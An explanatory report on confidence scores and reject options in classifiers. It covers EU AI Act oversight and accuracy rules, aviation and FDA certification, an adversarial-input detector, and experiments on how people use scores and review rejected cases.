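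However, no reviewers took part. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of the rejected cases right, regardless of which cases were rejected. One agent, Gemini-3.1-Pro, qualified only because its threshold sent every case to review, so the system's 90% reliability was just the accuracy assumed for reviewers. The study therefore demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show that any of these hospital audits would be reliable in practice.

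To make the assumption of 90% reviewer accuracy easier to check, the researchers calculated the lowest accuracy at which each system would still qualify. Reviewers would need to be right on 67.7% of the cases they receive with Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.0% with GPT-5.6-Luna, only one percentage point below the assumed figure. A hospital could measure its own reviewers' accuracy on a sample of rejected cases and compare the lower limit of that estimate with these figures, because the sample is subject to chance.

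## What regulators and certification rules ask for

A deployer needs to know whether any rule requires it to prove its system's error rate. Laws and regulations are binding. Guidance describes what an authority expects, and draft guidance can still change. Standards are voluntary, but an authority can recognize one as a way to meet the law.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or migration control. Others are products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, or safety components of those products.

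Articles 13 (information for deployers), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy) of the EU AI Act matter most for a confidence score. As of December 2026, none of them applies. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the original dates, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are fixed, so the articles will apply even if the standards are still missing. In general, a system on the market before its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining a classifier for a new purpose would probably count as such a change, but moving its threshold might not.

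The inspection system used as an example throughout would probably not be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Its recitals exclude systems that serve only the non-safety aspects of quality control, such as finding scratches. A system meant to keep cracked parts out of lifts would be harder to classify.

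### Whether the score must be calibrated

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could change that accuracy. "Where applicable", they must also help deployers interpret the output. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

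None of the three articles mentions calibration or requires a system to show a score, but they arguably rule out some uncalibrated scores. If a screen shows "90% certain" beside answers that are right only 70% of the time, an operator who takes the words literally will misinterpret the output. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces a passage that urges providers to describe performance without misleading statements, although recitals only help to interpret the law and create no duties.

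However, a provider could call the same number a ranking score, explain that it isn't a probability, and publish the coverage and error rate at each threshold. The deployer could then use the system correctly even if the score isn't calibrated. The Act therefore seems to require usable and truthful information, which includes evidence of calibration only if the provider presents the score as a probability. Nobody has tested this reading in enforcement, because the articles don't apply yet.

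The accuracy declaration may also omit the figures that a deployer with a reject option most needs: the share of cases accepted at a given threshold and the error rate among them. A provider could truthfully declare that the inspection classifier is 92% accurate without stating that a threshold of 0.9 accepts 70% of the photographs with an error rate of 2%. The instructions should also include those figures, because the deployer needs them to know the threshold's effect.

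### The power to disregard an output

Under Article 14, in the European Commission's edition, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
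- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

A reject option alone doesn't provide all of this, because people see only the cases the system rejects. In the inspection test, the operator reviewed 300 photographs, but the 700 that nobody reviewed included 14 errors. To override one of those decisions, the operator needs a way to find an accepted part, change its label and take it off the line. The Act doesn't require a person to check every part, but the power to reverse a decision is of little use if the operator can't see the decision or the part has already left the factory.

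Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. However high the confidence score, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

It is less clear how to prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but it refers to the June 2024 text, which predates the Omnibus. The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their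 staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### European standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the matching legal requirements. The European Commission has requested standards on subjects including human oversight and accuracy, according to its *General FAQ*.

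Neither was ready by the autumn of 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard had come out, on quality management for AI providers. A standard of that kind can help a provider organise its work, but it doesn't specify what a confidence score of 0.9 must mean.

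The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a planned fourth part, on accuracy, that will set requirements for AI systems in every sector. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed two international standards, one on measuring classifier performance and one on human oversight, as still under development in July. Until such documents are final, providers have to argue from the wording of the Act, and certifiers have no agreed test to apply.

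### Failure budgets in aviation

Aviation authorities start from the consequences of a failure. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) summarizes the European regulation as requiring aircraft systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions. Authorities accept certain industry standards as ways to show that a system meets this requirement. The main standard for whole systems is ARP4754A, published by SAE International, an engineering association.

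Under this standard, engineers list what each system does, how each function could fail and how serious each failure would be. The seriousness determines the permitted probability of the failure and an assurance level, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). The assurance level determines how strictly the developers must work. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an invented example for an aircraft that lands itself.

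| Failure | Seriousness | Permitted probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic (A) | 1 in 1 billion |
| Wrong latitude | Hazardous (B) | 1 in 10 million |
| Runway not detected | Major (C) | 1 in 10,000 |

Only runway detection uses machine learning here. The network is allowed a comparatively high failure rate because it doesn't control the aircraft directly, and conventional systems limit and monitor its output. Suppose a hazard is allowed to occur in at most 1 in 10 million approaches, and it occurs only if the network fails and a separate monitor misses the failure. If the monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000, the network can be allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches. The engineers also have to show that the network and the monitor fail independently.

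#### Why a raw score does not fit the budget

A network's raw score of 0.9999 does not establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000, because nobody has shown that answers with this score are wrong once in 10,000 times. The score also comes from the component whose failures the certifier wants to limit. If the network gives a wrong answer on an unfamiliar runway, its score may be wrong for the same reason.

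Even a calibrated score can't be compared directly with the failure budget, because the score applies to one image and the budget to a whole approach. Suppose the network processes 100 images per approach and a single error is enough to cause a failure. If the errors are independent, the network can be wrong on only about 1 image in a million to meet the budget. If they all fall on the same few approaches, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 images would meet it. The scores alone are not enough to work out which limit applies.

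How much of the budget a condition uses also depends on how often it occurs. If 1% of approaches take place in fog and the network misses the runway in 1% of those, fog alone uses up the 1 in 10,000. Durand and colleagues therefore require the applicant to define every operating condition and its expected share. A separate team keeps a "certification set" that the developers never see, in which rare conditions are weighted by how often they occur in operation. This gives an estimate of the network's failure probability over all its operating conditions. By the arithmetic of the previous section, supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

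According to Durand and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards the estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. Software standards also require developers to trace every line of code to a requirement, but none of a network's millions of learned numbers corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway in rain".

### Aviation guidance and the joint standard

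EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA expects applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the intended operating conditions and whether confidence in the output is high enough. Training must cover what users should do when either monitor raises a warning. A reject option in an aircraft therefore needs a crew procedure as well as a threshold. In November 2025 EASA published proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness, which create no duties until the agency adopts them.

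The Omnibus connects aviation law to the AI Act without putting aircraft under the Act's ordinary procedures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out a new paragraph for seven articles of the aviation regulation. Under that paragraph, the EU must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 to 15, when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. This duty applies to the rule-makers, so an aircraft manufacturer can't treat Article 14 as a certification checklist.

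SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues could refer only to interim reports and expected that a final, accepted standard might take several more years. After publication, an authority would still have to accept the standard as a way of complying with the regulation, as with ARP4754A.

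#### Rejecting on disagreement

Working within the existing rules, Dmitriev and colleagues designed a system that withholds doubtful outputs by comparing two networks rather than relying on one network's score. Both networks detect airport signs in the same camera image. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both detect the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The system is meant to warn pilots of dangerous situations on the ground, such as crossing a holding line without permission, or to trigger the brakes.

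To make shared mistakes less likely, the developers used two network designs, two programming languages and images from two flight simulators, and had different people build the two networks. They reason that each network then needs only assurance level D for the whole system to reach level C.

The monitor measures how much the two networks' predicted sign positions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match, and rejects anything below 0.32. The developers chose this value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The threshold is therefore based on workload and doesn't limit the error rate of the accepted answers. Both networks could also misread the same dirty sign. The study shows how a reject option could fit into an aviation safety case, but it used simulated images and didn't lead to an approved product.

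### DEM: judging each output in service

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes to "certify" individual outputs while the network is running, instead of the network as a whole. It addresses adversarial inputs, which contain changes that a person would hardly notice but that make a network give the wrong answer. The method relies on the idea that small random changes to the image should often flip an adversarial answer but leave a correct one unchanged.

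For each new image, DEM follows four steps:

1. It runs the network and records the proposed class, such as "cat".
2. It makes 1,000 copies of the image with small random changes.
3. It runs the network on every copy and counts the "hits", the copies that still get the answer "cat".
4. If the number of hits exceeds a threshold, it certifies the answer. Otherwise it flags the answer for further analysis, for example by a person.

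DEM is therefore a reject option that uses the number of hits as its score. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, and the check took less than 0.003 seconds per image on a laptop.

The size of the random changes matters. If they are too small, even an adversarial answer survives, and if they are too large, correct answers flip as well. Katz and colleagues choose the size and the threshold separately for each class, using correctly classified images and attacked versions of them. They try 150 sizes, from 0.1% to 15%, with every possible threshold, and keep the pair with the highest value of

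0.3 × (share of correct images certified) + 0.7 × (share of attacked images flagged)

The larger weight reflects their view that passing an attacked image is worse than sending a good one to review.

#### Test results

The tests used two networks and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers removed every image that a network misclassified, then used 80% of the rest to choose the settings and the other 20% to test them. They created the attacked images with a standard method that changed pixel values by at most 0.5%. For comparison, they used LID, an older detector that examines values inside the network. The next table shows the results for one network, a ResNet. The last row is calculated from the results for all ten classes.

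| Class | DEM: correct images certified | DEM: attacked images flagged | LID: correct images accepted | LID: attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% | 76% | 54% |
| Ship | 88% | 96% | 79% | 57% |
| Horse | 65% | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% | 74% | 52% |
| All ten | 74% | 93% | 79% | 48% |

DEM caught nearly twice as many attacked images as LID but accepted slightly fewer correctly classified ones. A reviewer would see almost none of the correctly classified frogs but half of the correctly classified cats, which supports setting a separate threshold for each class.

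A second version of DEM uses two thresholds per class. It certifies answers with many hits, marks those with few as adversarial, and calls the rest "unknown", so people need to review only the unknown group. The target precision was at least 85% for certified answers and at least 80% for answers marked as adversarial. The settings came from the calibration data and left no safety margin, and 13 of the 40 test results fell below these targets.

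#### Distance from a failure budget

DEM produces a count of hits for each output, although Katz and colleagues write that it calculates the probability of misclassification. Like an ensemble vote, that count does not give a definite probability of error until someone measures how often answers with, say, 990 hits are wrong in service.

The 7% of attacked images that slipped through can't go into the budget directly either, because the risk also depends on how often such images occur, which nobody knows. For a system that makes one decision an hour, a limit of 1 in 1 billion per hour would require attacked images to be rarer than about 1.4 in 100 million. This calculation leaves out all other errors. An attacker who knew about DEM could also look for wrong answers that survive small changes.

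The larger gap is that the test left out ordinary mistakes. The ResNet classified only 88.35% of the original test images correctly, and the images it got wrong were removed, so the test provides no evidence on whether DEM would catch such mistakes. A network that consistently takes a certain kind of cat for a dog may do so for all 1,000 copies, and DEM would then certify the mistake.

Katz and colleagues say that detection in some classes is good enough for aerospace requirements, but that the overall results do not meet certification standards. The claim about individual classes seems too strong. The best class, frogs, had 452 attacked images, and even a perfect result on those would only support a miss rate below about 7 in 1,000. DEM could be useful as one layer in a larger system if testing shows that it also catches ordinary errors.

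### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding rules for particular types of device. One rule, 21 CFR 892.2080, covers software that helps radiologists see urgent scans first. The labelling must describe the intended patients, the situations in which the software may fail, and the test results with their statistical uncertainty, for example as confidence intervals. These intervals show how precisely the maker has measured the device's performance across many patients, but the rule doesn't require a confidence score for each scan.

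In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on devices that use AI. The draft recommends that makers tell users how well a device performs, which data they tested it on and what its known limitations are. FDA guidance isn't binding even in its final form, and a newer version may have replaced this draft.

US law also allows a device maker to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the device, how the maker will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, changes within it need no new application. For a classifier with a reject option, such a plan could allow the maker to move the threshold between 0.90 and 0.95, as long as a new test confirms the required error rate each time.

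### A file for the certifier

A certifier needs enough information to understand what a score means and to check it. The next table lists what a suitable file contains, using the inspection system as an example and assuming that a new test gave the same results as before. The last column shows what the AI Act will require of high-risk systems. Anything else in the file is good practice that the Act does not require.

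| Item | Example entry | Required by the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The proposed class matches the experts' label for the part | Partly: the system's purpose and, where applicable, help in interpreting the output |
| Population | Matte and glossy parts from one production line, photographed with one type of camera | Partly: circumstances that affect accuracy and, when appropriate, a description of the data |
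| Calibration evidence | Reliability diagram, number of cases per bin, ECE and Brier score | No |
| Threshold | 0.9, how the deployer chose it, and who may change it | Not by name, but the instructions must describe oversight measures, which may include it |
| Bound on errors | 14 errors in 700 accepted cases, 95% upper limit 3.1%, coverage 70% | Partly: accuracy and its metrics, but no upper limit |
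| Review path | 300 of 1,000 cases go to operators, who are wrong on 10% of them; how to reverse an accepted decision | Partly: oversight measures and the power to override, but no measured error rate for reviewers |
| Change control | Version numbers, planned changes, and the tests that each change triggers | Partly: planned changes, if any, and maintenance, including software updates |

Other fields make some of these items compulsory. The FDA's rule for urgent scans requires test results to include statistical uncertainty, and an aviation safety assessment needs evidence that the component meets its failure budget. In all three fields, calibration evidence is good practice but optional unless someone relies on the score as a probability. It is then necessary, because nothing else in the file can justify the number.

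A single grade is a poor substitute for the separate items it summarizes. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose a score from 0 to 100 that combines development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. With equal weights, a system that scores 50 on verification and 95 on the other three gets 83.75, which is "Strong Assurance" on their scale. A certifier who saw only the grade would not know that verification was weak.

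Durand and colleagues' trial system, which recognizes vehicles from the air, also shows why the file needs an entry on change control. Monitoring found vehicles and conditions in use that were missing from the system's original data, but the developers had no structured process for updating it after certification. A deployer in that position has to choose between keeping a classifier that no longer fits its cases and installing one that the evidence in the file doesn't cover. Durand and colleagues recommend recording every change to the test data as an engineering change, along with the exact model tested on that data, so that a certifier can match each result to the version in service.

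## How people use the score and decide rejected cases

A reject option reduces errors only if people do better than the classifier on the cases it hands over. In the inspection example, the 90% accuracy of operators on those cases is an assumption. Testing the classifier can't establish that figure, because it depends on how hard the rejected cases are for people and on what the screen shows them. The studies of the case-based score described earlier measured understanding and preference, so measuring accuracy requires experiments that record people's decisions.

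### Showing the score beside the machine's answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a score helps people judge when to rely on a model. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, saw information from the model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. A correct final choice earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

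Half of the participants saw a confidence score, expressed as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The model was well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were more common than in normal use.

Showing the confidence score changed people's reliance on the model as intended. When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score switched to the model's answer more often than people who didn't. Below 80%, the two groups differed little. Without the score, people relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The effect was the same when participants had to decide whether to delegate to the model without seeing its answer.

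Yet the final answers were not significantly more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate in every band of confidence. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and more often it is the one with the higher accuracy. So even in the least confident band, the model's answer was more likely to be right when the two disagreed. In the most confident band, people seldom disagreed with the model, so they had little to gain from switching to its answer. Knowing when a model is likely to be wrong therefore helps only people who are more accurate than the model in those cases.

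Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants such an advantage by removing marital status, the most important of the eight facts, from the model but not from the participants' screens. This did not significantly change people's reliance on the model, perhaps because its accuracy on a separate test fell only from 84% to 83%.

The score is even less useful to the operator in a system with a reject option. With a threshold of 0.9, the operator never sees the most confident cases, which are the ones where the score changed people's behavior most.

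#### Clinicians and ultrasound images

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Participants judged ten images without the system, then ten in each of four stages with its help. The system first suggested a diagnosis, then added probabilities, then marked the suspected tumor, and finally marked areas of high and low confidence. The underlying model was right 81% of the time.

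The analysis compared images with a score to images with only a suggestion. Scores below 90% reduced trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points on five-point scales, and clinicians spent longer on those images. Scores of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.169) or agreement (p = 0.121), although according to the paper's abstract they substantially increased trust.

The paper also reports that high scores lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), which it attributes to overreliance. It reports a drop of 8.7 points with low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). If these p-values are correct, the first estimate was about 30 times as precise as the second, whereas the two estimates are almost equally precise for the other three outcomes. Swapping the p-values would remove the discrepancy, so the paper probably lists them the wrong way round. If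 so, the significant drop occurred on the low-score images, which were presumably harder, and the study gives no evidence that high scores caused overreliance.

All the clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, and the low-score images were different images from the rest. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of practice, fatigue and difficulty. It does suggest that a low score makes clinicians more cautious, which is a modest benefit.

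#### Learning what a score is worth

People can learn to correct a misleading score if they find out quickly whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, the AI's claim about which color had the most dots, and its confidence. In each of 50 rounds, participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colors in fact had equal numbers of dots, so participants could rely only on the score. The researchers made the score informative enough that someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

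| Type of score | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high means probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the reversed score, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people convert the displayed confidence c into a belief v that the AI is right:

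log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to the score. A person with the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, treats a displayed 90% as about 89%, but 50% as about 65% and 10% as about 29%. New users therefore tend to trust the AI too much when its score is low. Feedback corrects this, because b and w shift after each trial in proportion to the gap between the person's belief and the outcome.

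An inspector may learn weeks later, or never, whether a part was cracked. The experiment doesn't show that people can recalibrate a score under those conditions, so the deployer should calibrate it for them. A model update that changes the scale would also invalidate what operators have learned about the score.

#### When people become surer but no more accurate

A display can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This effect is harmless if the AI's certainty is justified, but it is a reason not to use an operator's stated confidence as an independent check on the AI.

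In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants (about 27, judging from the statistics) answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose substantially after they saw the AI's answer, but only to 49.8%, far below what they should have achieved by copying it every time. The explanation increased their confidence, but their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%. Each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds that they would accept a conflicting answer by about 42%. Asking people to answer first therefore makes them more likely to keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

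### Percentages, hedged words and sets

A system can express the same doubt as a percentage, as a label such as "low confidence", or in a sentence such as "I'm not sure, but this looks scratched". Nobody has established which works best. *When Should I Trust This?*, an October 2026 study of chatbots, says it is still unclear how these styles affect people's perceptions.

Hedged sentences seem to make people more cautious in general. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which hedging reduced users' confidence and their acceptance of the AI's answers without making their decisions more accurate. If a hedge lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it doesn't help an operator tell them apart. The same review cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance more than the model's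 stated confidence did. In joint question answering, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, though its effect depended on the quality of the explanation.

Showing uncertainty in more detail can also cause problems. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with language models, compared uncertainty marked on individual words, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. When relations were marked, people searched the web and followed links less often, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. An operator might similarly rely on a colored region in a photograph and skip the uncolored part.

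Developers can also adjust the displayed score to suit the way people read it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports that people made better decisions when an already calibrated score was corrected using prospect theory, an account of how people distort probabilities when they make decisions. The corrected score is no longer the probability of being right, so a deployer who tries this should keep the calibrated score for the threshold, the log and the certifier, and tell operators what the displayed number means.

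The prediction sets described earlier, such as "sound or scratched", contain no numbers to show which class is likelier. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this leaves the best way for a person to use them poorly defined. Sets can also include classes that an expert would dismiss at once. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts had given the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones. If an operator has to rule out "cracked" on every third photograph of an obviously sound part, they will lose time and soon stop trusting the sets.

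Of these options, Zhang and colleagues' wording, "correct N times out of 10" on similar cases, is the best supported for showing people when to rely on a machine. But all of these experiments studied people who receive advice from a machine, whereas an operator with a rejected case has to supply the answer.

### How well people decide rejected cases

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) directly studied rejected cases in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such pictures contain no animal, and a model filters those out. A person reviews a picture when the model's score falls in a middle range where the model is less reliable than a person.

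The researchers showed 198 people 80 rejected images each, 20 in each of four conditions, and asked whether an animal was present. They chose the images so that the model was wrong on exactly half. The last two accuracies in the table are calculated from averages in the paper.

| Message with the image | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56.5% |
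| The model deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy, but showing them its guess lowered their accuracy. Bondi and colleagues believe that the notice led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure time or attention.

The model's guess did harm because it influenced people most when it was wrong. Showing people only the guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. People followed the guess more when they were unsure themselves, and they tended to be unsure about the same images as the model. When the guess was right, most people already agreed with it, so it could improve fewer answers.

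These results also show that average accuracy can be misleading. A single volunteer was right about 96% of the time on ordinary images, while the paid participants, who had only brief training, were right about 60% of the time on the rejected ones. The gap exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because the groups differed and the researchers deliberately included many images that the model had misclassified. Still, a deployer who planned for 96% accuracy would expect far too much from review.

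Review could even make such a system worse. In the conditions without a guess, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model had right and 50.5% of those it had wrong. If the model is right on a share a of the rejected images, people's accuracy is therefore

50.5% + 15.8% × a

These participants would be as accurate as the model if it were right on about 60% of the images it rejects, and less accurate if it were right on more. The inspection classifier is right on 78% of its rejected photographs, so operators who performed like these participants would add errors.

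Bondi and colleagues warn that the exact effects may not carry over to other work. Two experts on the Serengeti images took the same test. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly.

#### A model that defers on part of a case

The word "defers" had a less welcome effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

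Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the model's scores for all three conditions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of potentially harmful scores. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so the system withheld every wrong prediction, and about 11% of the predictions it withheld were right. Real confidence scores don't separate right predictions from wrong ones that well.

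For conditions where the AI's predictions were potentially harmful, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions reversed only part of this drop. It also changed the type of error, as clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

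Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely, since it appeared beside scores for the other two. If so, they did this even though they had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe" the patient had the condition. In the Serengeti study, the model withheld the whole decision, so there was nothing to compare it with. A system that can reject one field of a form while filling in the others is closer to the clinical case, and its deployer should count missed positives separately when testing reviewers.

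Some evidence favors using the machine's prediction in uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a retrospective study of 130,838 breast images, found the best results when it combined the radiologists' decisions with the AI's in uncertain cases. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, rose from 54.8% to 83.9%, and specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, rose from 83.6% to 91.1%. If "combined" means that either one could raise the alarm, the radiologists' own readings must also have changed, because extra alarms can only lower specificity. A machine's weak prediction may still be useful when its mistakes differ from people's, and a program can combine its prediction with a person's decision without showing the person the prediction first.

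### Queues and rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means confirming the machine's proposed answer without examining the case. If the operator in the inspection example does this with all 300 rejected photographs, 66 errors pass. With the 14 errors among the accepted photographs, the total is 80 in 1,000, the same as with no reject option. The deployer still pays for 300 reviews, and its records show that a person approved every one.

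Long queues make this more tempting. At 30 seconds each, 300 photographs take two and a half hours. If 500 arrive and the operator still has only two and a half hours, each gets 18 seconds, and an error rate measured at 30 seconds no longer applies. The queueing models described earlier also predict less careful checks as work builds up.

On the other hand, a reject option can give people fewer cases to review, with errors more common among them. An operator who inspects all 1,000 photographs encounters a classifier error in about one of every 12 or 13, compared with one of every four or five among the rejected photographs. People probably find it easier to stay alert when they find errors that often, and the higher accuracy of participants who knew that the model had deferred is consistent with this.

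The time saved can be large but is easy to overstate. Bondi and colleagues estimate that rejecting 1% of images would cut a month's reviewing from 302 hours to about 3. The 302 hours assumes about 10 seconds for each of 109,000 images, although the paper gives 1 second for easy ones. If only the rejected 1% take 10 seconds and the rest take 1, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours. The saving is still around 90%, but the rejected 1% of images account for more than 8% of those 33 hours. Deployers should therefore base staffing on review time, measured on rejected cases.

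### Breast screening in Germany

Breast cancer screening tests these ideas on a much larger scale. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. Only about 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, so radiologists mostly read healthy scans.

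*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study in which 12 sites added software called Vara MG to this process. The software gave each examination a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and applied two thresholds.

- Below the lower threshold, the examination got a "normal" tag, which radiologists could see in their worklist before reading it.
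- Above the upper threshold, the software prepared a "safety net" but showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious, an alert appeared, marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.
- In between, the software gave no opinion.

The developers set the thresholds on older data so that the system would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. This resembles a reject option with an uncertain middle range, except that radiologists still read every examination.

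Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read examinations from 461,818 women. They chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported software. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software. After statistical adjustment, the radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, 17.6% more than the 5.7 in the control group (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

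#### What the comparison can support

Letting the radiologists choose their software nearly undermined the study. Some used the AI software to work quickly through the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The control group therefore received more of the scans likely to show cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis.

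They adjusted for the software's tag and for the team of radiologists, giving most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group. The adjustment increased the difference in detection rates from about 8% (6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group against 6.0) to 17.6%. It also reversed the difference in recalls, which had clearly been more common in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The reversal probably comes from differences between the teams, since the AI group had more scans tagged normal and correcting for the tag alone would have widened the gap.

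Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results. In a check where no effect was expected, the estimate was 0.8%, but the interval was wide, from −9.9% to 11.6%. These analyses can't rule out that radiologists chose their software for reasons missing from the data. A study of this kind can show that an arrangement works in ordinary clinics, with many readers and machines from five manufacturers, and that no large harm appeared, but it is weaker evidence about the exact size of the benefit.

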